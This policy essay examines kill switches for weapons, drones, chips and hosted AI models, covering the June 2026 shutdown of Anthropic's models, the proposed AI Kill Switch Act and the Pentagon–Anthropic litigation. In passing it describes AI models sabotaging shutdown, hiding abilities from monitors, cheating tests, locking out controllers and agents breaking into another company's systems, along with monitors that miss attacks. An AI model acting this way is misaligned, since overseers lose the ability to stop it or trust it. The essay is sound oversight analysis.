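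In 2007 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of arms-exporting countries, agreed to add launch controls to newly designed portable missiles as the technology became available, provided that the controls didn't make the missiles less effective for lawful users. That condition is hard to meet. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an army fires 1,000 missiles in a war and loses 100 to thieves. If a lock fails to open 2% of the time, 20 soldiers facing aircraft will have missiles that don't work. If the lock stops 90% of thieves, 90 of the stolen missiles will be useless. Airline passengers would welcome that exchange, but the soldiers would bear all of the added risk and get little of the benefit.

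Armed forces have been more willing to accept limits that take effect after a weapon has served its purpose. A 1996 international agreement requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to self-destruct within 30 days. A backup, such as a battery that runs down, must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. These mechanisms need no outside signal, and an army rarely wants an old minefield in its own path.

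Locks on nuclear weapons and scattered mines seldom get in the way at the moment of use. A nuclear crew acts only on orders from above, and the order can include the code. A lock is more likely to hinder a soldier with a portable missile, who may have a few seconds to decide and nobody to ask. Buyers of foreign weapons also worry that the supplier might use the switch against them.

### Locks for autonomous drones

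A remote stop command is unreliable for an autonomous attack drone that has to work under jamming. The jamming also blocks the command, and the drone may cut its own communications anyway, as in De Luca-Baratta and Curtis's example. Anyone who wants to keep captured or stolen drones from working has to build a limit into them before sending them out.

| Control | What it depends on in flight | Effect of jamming | Main weakness |
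|---|---|---|---|
| Remote stop command | A radio or satellite link | Blocks it | Fails when the drone is out of contact |
| Expiring permission | A clock or counter that captors can't reset | None | Captors can use the drone until the permission runs out |
| Limit on place | A trustworthy position | Can hide or falsify the position | The permitted area changes as the front moves |
| Limit on flight time | A timer | None | Does not prevent another launch |

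Expiring permissions work like offline licensing for chips, but missing a renewal has different consequences for a military unit than for a data centre, which would lose money. If a brigade renews its drones' permissions every seven days and the enemy captures a truckload two days after a renewal, the enemy can use them for five days. If the enemy surrounds the brigade for ten days and it can't renew, its own drones stop working by the seventh day, perhaps when it needs them most.

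One way to reduce this problem is to keep the key in the launcher, which would issue a permission for each flight. A one-way drone needs permission for only an hour or so. Captors who took the drones without the launcher could not fly them, but a surrounded unit with its own launcher could keep flying its drones. The launcher would still need its own protection, including a code or an expiry date, or captors who took both could fly the drones.

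A more basic problem with geographic limits is that both sides on a battlefield jam and falsify GPS signals. If a drone shuts down when it can't establish its location, the enemy can disable it by jamming, but if it keeps flying, a thief with a jammer can use it anywhere. Some drones navigate without GPS by comparing what their cameras see with stored maps, and a supplier could load maps only for the permitted region. That would hinder a thief who lacked maps of other places, but not one who wanted to use the drone nearby.

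A check before take-off avoids some of these problems, since the crew usually knows the drone's location and has time to fix a fault. It is also safer for bystanders, because a switch that stops an armed drone in the air may drop it on people below. But a pre-flight check can't recall a drone after a mistaken launch. An army that wants that ability has to keep some link open or set a short flight limit, and accept that the drone may sometimes abort just before it reaches its target.

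The lock should probably protect the AI model first, because the model is the hardest part to replace. Anyone can buy another motor or control board, but a good target-recognition model depends on scarce data, such as Ukraine's labelled battlefield footage. A supplier could encrypt the model so that only a valid permission unlocks it. Without that permission, thieves would have an ordinary remote-controlled drone, which could still do harm. To get the AI, they would have to break the encryption or recover the model from a drone that was already running it.

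### Drones without a manufacturer

Many drones have no manufacturer that could install a remote switch. Hobbyists and armies assemble them from motors, batteries, cameras and control boards from dozens of factories, and run them on free software such as ArduPilot. Ukraine used ArduPilot, which began as a hobby project almost two decades earlier, when it attacked Russian bomber bases in June 2025 with drones hidden in lorries. ArduPilot's developers have pledged not to knowingly help people turn it into a weapon, but they publish the source code, so anybody can change it without asking them.

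For the same reason, a switch in open-source software would not last. Users could delete it or keep using an earlier version. A legal requirement for switches would therefore mainly affect companies that sell finished drones, and might encourage irresponsible buyers to turn to home-made ones. It could still be useful against groups that lack the skill to build their own, as long as such groups remain. But a course like the one the separatists in Mali described can teach people to assemble a drone as well as fly it.

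Suppliers of specialised parts have a little more influence. An autonomous drone needs a small, efficient computer to run its AI model, and fewer companies make these computers than make motors. But the computers also go into cameras, robots and farm machines, and a single drone needs only one, so tracking them would be much harder than tracking the thousands of expensive chips in a data centre.

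International discussions have done more to recognise the spread of military AI to armed groups than to find remedies for it. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) facilitated five regional meetings on military AI in 2025. Participants consistently raised the spread of AI-enabled capabilities to non-state armed groups, according to Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, UNIDIR's 2026 summary of the meetings. They also mentioned dual-use technology and insecure supply chains. This is good evidence that governments in very different regions share the concern, but it doesn't show how much AI armed groups have obtained.

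The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch government set up in 2023, focused on how states should behave. *Responsible by Design* (2025), its report, makes five core recommendations, including a binding agreement to keep decisions on using nuclear weapons under human control and national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life. None of the five deals specifically with keeping AI away from armed groups. But the commission wants legal and ethical requirements to shape a system from the earliest design stage until its retirement. A state that followed this advice could include a lock against theft among those requirements, which would be much cheaper than adding one after delivery.

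The commission also says that, under international law, a state is usually responsible for an armed group's use of force only if it effectively controls the group. A government that gives drones to rebels and then loses control of them may therefore not be responsible for the attacks, although other rules on arms transfers might still apply. This weakens its incentive to pay for a lock that would protect other countries' citizens.

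Participants in the UNIDIR meetings increasingly saw structured engagement with industry as necessary, because companies shape military AI through their design choices, their data, and the maintenance and support they provide after delivery. A company could also install a switch or refuse an update at these points. The volunteers who maintain open-source flight software make design choices too, but they have no customers to vet or service to withdraw.

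## Deciding who may use a switch, and on what terms

Whoever controls a remote switch has power over every customer who depends on the product, including those who have done nothing wrong. In October 2026, Ukraine's drones began losing their Starshield connections because of a speed limit. The Ukrainian government could not establish who had imposed the limit, so it did not know whom to ask to lift it. Buyers therefore need to know the rules for using a switch as well as how it works.

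### Six rules to settle in advance

The American government had settled very few of these rules before the June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

| Rule | What fails without it | What happened in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may order it | A well-connected rival can start a shutdown, or nobody answers for it | One company's chief executive alerted a cabinet secretary, and another secretary sent the order |
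| On what evidence | An untested claim can decide the outcome | The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was |
| For which users | Honest users lose the product too | The order covered all foreigners, and Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality |
| With what notice | Customers have no time to arrange a substitute | The order took effect at once |
| How it ends | The shutdown lasts until somebody negotiates a way out | The government published no conditions, and the models stayed off for 18 days |
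| Who pays for errors | The person giving the order has little reason to be careful | Customers bore their own losses |

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how the order came about. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed his researchers' finding to the Treasury Secretary, and the Commerce Secretary's letter followed within about a day. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. It may have acted in good faith, but rivals will be tempted to abuse a process that depends on knowing a cabinet secretary.

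Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government published neither the order nor its reasons. It suggested that the Commerce Department explain the threat, the steps that would remove it, and whether other models had similar weaknesses. Officials have a reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, but they could give the details to the company and an outside reviewer and publish only a summary.

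The rules also have to apply to every supplier. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon and was already in a dispute with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. Even if the order was justified, these circumstances made it look like a punishment.

Giving notice of a shutdown is difficult because a warning to honest customers also reaches attackers, who could hurry to finish their work. The holder of the switch can avoid this by telling customers in advance what would happen in any shutdown, such as which older model would take over and for how long. A hospital could then test its systems on the older model before a shutdown.

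Compensation involves a similar trade-off. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the order, told the court that losing access was making its business less viable. If customers bear all such losses, officials can be careless without facing consequences, but they may hesitate in a real emergency if the government has to pay for every shutdown. A reasonable compromise would be for the government to pay only when a reviewer finds that an order lacked the required evidence or lasted too long.

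### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Congressmen Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would put some of these rules into law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do any of these things after certain incidents.

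The bill covers a model if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, the company offers it to others, for instance over the internet, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Models offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The department would update these definitions every year and could widen or narrow them.

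Any of four kinds of incident would allow the Secretary to act:

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the model down, or interference with one.
- Behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
- Concealment by the model of an ability, intention or action from a system that monitors it or can shut it down.
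- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning about it. Before giving an order, the Secretary would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate, so it might only require the company to slow the model down. The company would then have to tell users, as far as practicable, how the order affected them.

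Fines would be up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that earned $500 million a year from its model would take in about $1.4 million a day, so it could hardly afford to defy an order. One that earned $50 billion would take in about $137 million a day and might prefer to pay the fine, although the Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order.

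None of the four triggers applies during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. This exemption lets developers provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without risking a shutdown, but it may exclude the incident that prompted the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the July break-in at Hugging Face began inside an OpenAI test with an unreleased model. The department could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents reached another company's computers, but the bill does not settle the question.

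Lieu's office also cited the June shutdown, saying officials had needed to "awkwardly use an export law". But the new bill probably would not have authorised that shutdown either. Amazon's researchers were testing Fable 5, the model did not resist anyone, and nobody reported deaths or damage on the scale the bill requires. The bill mainly covers models that escape their operators' control. If a criminal misused a normally working model, the Secretary would usually have to wait for ten deaths or $100 million of damage. The requirement that companies be able to suspend accounts that break the law is more useful against misuse, though most hosts can already do this.

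The loss-of-control trigger has the opposite problem, because read literally it covers trivial failures. A programming assistant that cheats to pass a test would meet it, since the assistant is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. The proportionality requirement would limit the Secretary's response, but the Secretary would still decide which of many minor failures deserved an order.

The bill does better on appeals than the June order did. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. But the order would stay in force while the Secretary reconsidered, and if the Secretary didn't answer, the request would count as refused. The bill sets no expiry date and offers no compensation. Its appeal provisions mention only the company, so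 a customer like Legion would have to find another legal route.

Supporters include Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI, which all campaign on AI risks. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", because customers will trust developers who can stop their systems. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut down these systems. That is strong support for having a switch, but it doesn't show whether voters would trust a particular official to use it.

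The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) complained that good science fiction makes for bad policy. It began with an imaginary AI that had changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its controllers. A legal duty to keep a switch would be little help if the model could disable the switch first. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, were more concerned about the people in charge, and warned that lawmakers had left it dangerously unclear who would use such switches, what they would shut off, and when that would be justified.

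In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January. House Democrats had just elected him to their fourth-highest post, so he would be in a stronger position to try again if it failed.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the government was the customer and feared that a supplier might interfere with a product it relied on. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a special version of Claude, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and in late February Anthropic refused to drop its two limits.

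President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for products that someone might sabotage or subvert, and gave Pentagon staff up to 180 days to remove the company's products.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, wrote the memo that justified the designation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.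 Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic replied in April that it had no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon had deployed and could not see how the Pentagon used them. It added that the Pentagon could test each model before deploying it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) supports much of this account. Claude Gov's monitor scores requests for risk, but it can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The two limits on use were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

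The same ruling describes a smaller incident in which a supplier's controls did hinder the government. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Nothing suggested that Anthropic had done this on purpose, and it worked with the agency to fix the problem. A filter designed for the public can evidently obstruct an official user unintentionally.

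The courts reached different conclusions because Anthropic was challenging designations under two different laws. On 27 August the California court struck down the first designation. It found that the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a backdoor, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

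On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the broader 2018 law covers any person who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. It accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions". It did not think the lack of a kill switch settled the matter, because Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever.

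Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a contractor openly enforcing limits on how customers use its product. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. The CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling left contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

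The majority was right that a supplier doesn't need a kill switch to have power over a customer, just as the United States could weaken Iran's F-14s by withholding spare parts. But every AI company that trains new versions has this power. The Pentagon could protect itself better by testing each version before adopting it, keeping the previous one available, and being ready to change suppliers. Excluding the company that stated its limits openly gives the others a reason to hide theirs.

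The Pentagon's underlying worry was still reasonable, as Ukraine's losses under the Starshield speed cap later showed.

### Chips, fighters and office software

Foreign buyers also worry that another country's government might use the switches. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, one of its weakened export chips. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted advanced chips to carry tracking features, so the Chip Security Act was causing distrust before Congress had passed it.

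Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of the chips in the quarter that ended in April 2025, but only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. The American government had blocked sales from April to July, and China was already trying to replace American chips with its own, so fear of a switch doesn't explain the whole fall. A backdoor allegation gave officials a convenient reason to replace American chips faster, whether or not they believed it.

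Europeans had a similar argument about the F-35, an American fighter aircraft. In March 2025 the United States briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, and people in several allied countries asked whether it could also disable their F-35s. The Pentagon said the aircraft had no kill switch. But foreign air forces depend on the United States for spare parts, software updates and data about enemy defences, so it could gradually make the aircraft much less useful by withholding them.

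Portugal's defence minister cited American unpredictability as a reason for caution about buying the F-35, and Spain chose European aircraft instead. But Britain, Belgium and Denmark all decided in 2025 to buy more F-35s. Denmark did so while President Trump was talking about taking over Greenland, part of the Danish kingdom. Evidently, a government may distrust a supplier and still buy from it when no alternative is as good.

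Office software is much easier to replace than a fighter jet. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to a Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions. Microsoft denied cutting off services to the court itself. Later that year the court decided to move to openDesk, a German package of open-source office programs.

The June 2026 shutdown raised the same worries about AI models. The think tank CEPA wrote that the shutdown had angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. The newsletter article *Fable's Return and Fallout* argued that such restrictions give other countries a strong incentive to build their own frontier models or turn to less restrictive partners. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, cautioned against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. That may well be true, but a European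 company that lost the model overnight suffered the same disruption whatever the order's intent.

### Whether a switch drives buyers to worse suppliers

Rasser warns that every unpredictable American shutdown could push developers, companies and governments towards Chinese models. This is plausible, especially because those models are cheap and many have open weights. But neither Rasser nor CEPA gives figures on how many customers left because of the June order. Growth in the use of Chinese models afterwards would not prove that the order drove customers away, since they might have switched to save money.

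The clearest cases involve users who had lost a service. Russian units turned to other satellites within days of losing Starlink, and the International Criminal Court changed its software within months. These cases show that buyers will leave, but not that they choose less scrupulous suppliers. The makers of openDesk, the court's new software, are no less responsible than Microsoft, but their product leaves an outside company with less power to switch it off.

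For misuse, that difference matters more than the new supplier's character. A bank that replaces a hosted model with downloaded weights gains independence and probably does no harm, but if an extortion gang does the same, nobody can close its account any more. The gang also has a stronger reason to leave than the bank, because it expects to be cut off.

A host could easily fail to notice from its sales figures that a shutdown has driven criminals beyond the reach of its switch. In an invented example, a host has 1,000 customers, 20 of them criminals. After a shutdown, 5% of the honest customers and half of the criminals move to open-weight models. The host loses 49 honest customers and 10 criminals, or about 6% of its customers, which might look like an ordinary bad month. But its switch now works against only half as many criminals.

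How easily buyers can replace a product that has a switch depends on the product. A satellite network takes years to build and an advanced chip is hard to copy, so a supplier of either can use a switch more than once before it loses its effect. A company can replace a hosted AI model much faster if an open-weight model is good enough. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue more generally that the United States cannot stop the spread of frontier AI through export controls. If they are right, a government that frequently shuts down hosted models will lose influence over the users it most wants to control.

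### How to limit the holder's power

An obvious safeguard is to require two officials to approve a shutdown, as with nuclear weapons. Suppose each official decides independently and would approve 90% of justified shutdowns and 10% of unjustified ones. Assume also that an unjustified shutdown lasts 18 days, as the June one did, unless a rule ends it sooner.

| Rule | Justified shutdowns that start at once | Average days lost per unjustified request |
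|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 90% | 1.8 |
| Two officials must agree first | 81% | 0.18 |
| One official can act for three days, and a second must agree to any extension | 90% | 0.45 |

The third rule seems best for emergencies. It is as fast as letting one official decide, but removes three-quarters of the harm from mistakes (0.1 × 3 + 0.01 × 15 = 0.45 days). The gain would be smaller if both officials relied on the same source, as the Treasury and Commerce Secretaries apparently did in June. The second official should therefore work for a different body and see the results of an independent test of the evidence.

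A foreign buyer might want its own government to be the second party. This would reassure an ally that buys fighters or chips, but it would make the switch useless if that government were the one acting irresponsibly.

Published criteria would let suppliers know what they have to fix, and let outsiders see whether officials treat all companies alike. Attackers could read the criteria too, and might try to stay just below the level that triggers a shutdown. The severity scale that Anthropic drafted with its partners could be a starting point, but a body that doesn't sell AI models should decide the final version.

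The holder of a switch can also respond without shutting everything off. Rasser proposes a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, tighter access for a moderate risk, and an emergency order only for an acute threat. Some companies already build narrower controls, such as a product from the software company MuleSoft that, according to Axios, can stop a single request, session, AI agent or company account.

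Courts have disagreed about whether officials must consider a milder measure. In a preliminary ruling in March 2026, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, a court criticised the Pentagon for not doing so before it designated Anthropic a risk. The appeals court accepted that the Pentagon could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. That may be acceptable when a customer is choosing what to buy, but a government that cuts off other people's access should have to look for a narrower option first.

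Officials may be more willing to slow a service than to shut it down, but a partial limit can still do serious harm, as Starshield's speed cap did. Partial limits therefore need the same rules on evidence, notice and expiry as full shutdowns.

Regular tests would show whether a switch works and what else it breaks. A host could move a small share of its customers to an older model for an hour each month. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the department check compliance after an order, but it doesn't require such tests beforehand.

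The monitoring that triggers a switch needs testing too. Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff have had to pause a suspicious agent unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. That rule helps only if the monitor raises an alarm. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times, the monitor missed 20 of them every time and caught only eight every time.

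Rasser's main proposal is a permanent agency to check the government's evidence. In an emergency, it would have 72 hours to test a claim and could then impose a temporary measure. A full written finding would be due within 30 days. If the agency missed a deadline, the restriction would lapse. Rasser thinks 72 hours is enough because the agency would already have examined each major model before release, so it would only have to compare the new claim with those results.

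The agency would be built around CAISI, the government's existing testing centre, which has completed more than 40 evaluations and has agreements with five leading developers. But CAISI has only about 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a properly equipped centre would need about $84 million a year. The Commerce Secretary, who signed the June order, can also dismiss CAISI's head at will, so Rasser wants fixed terms for the agency's leaders and protected funding. Without enough money and staff, the agency would miss its deadlines, and justified restrictions would lapse along with the mistaken ones.
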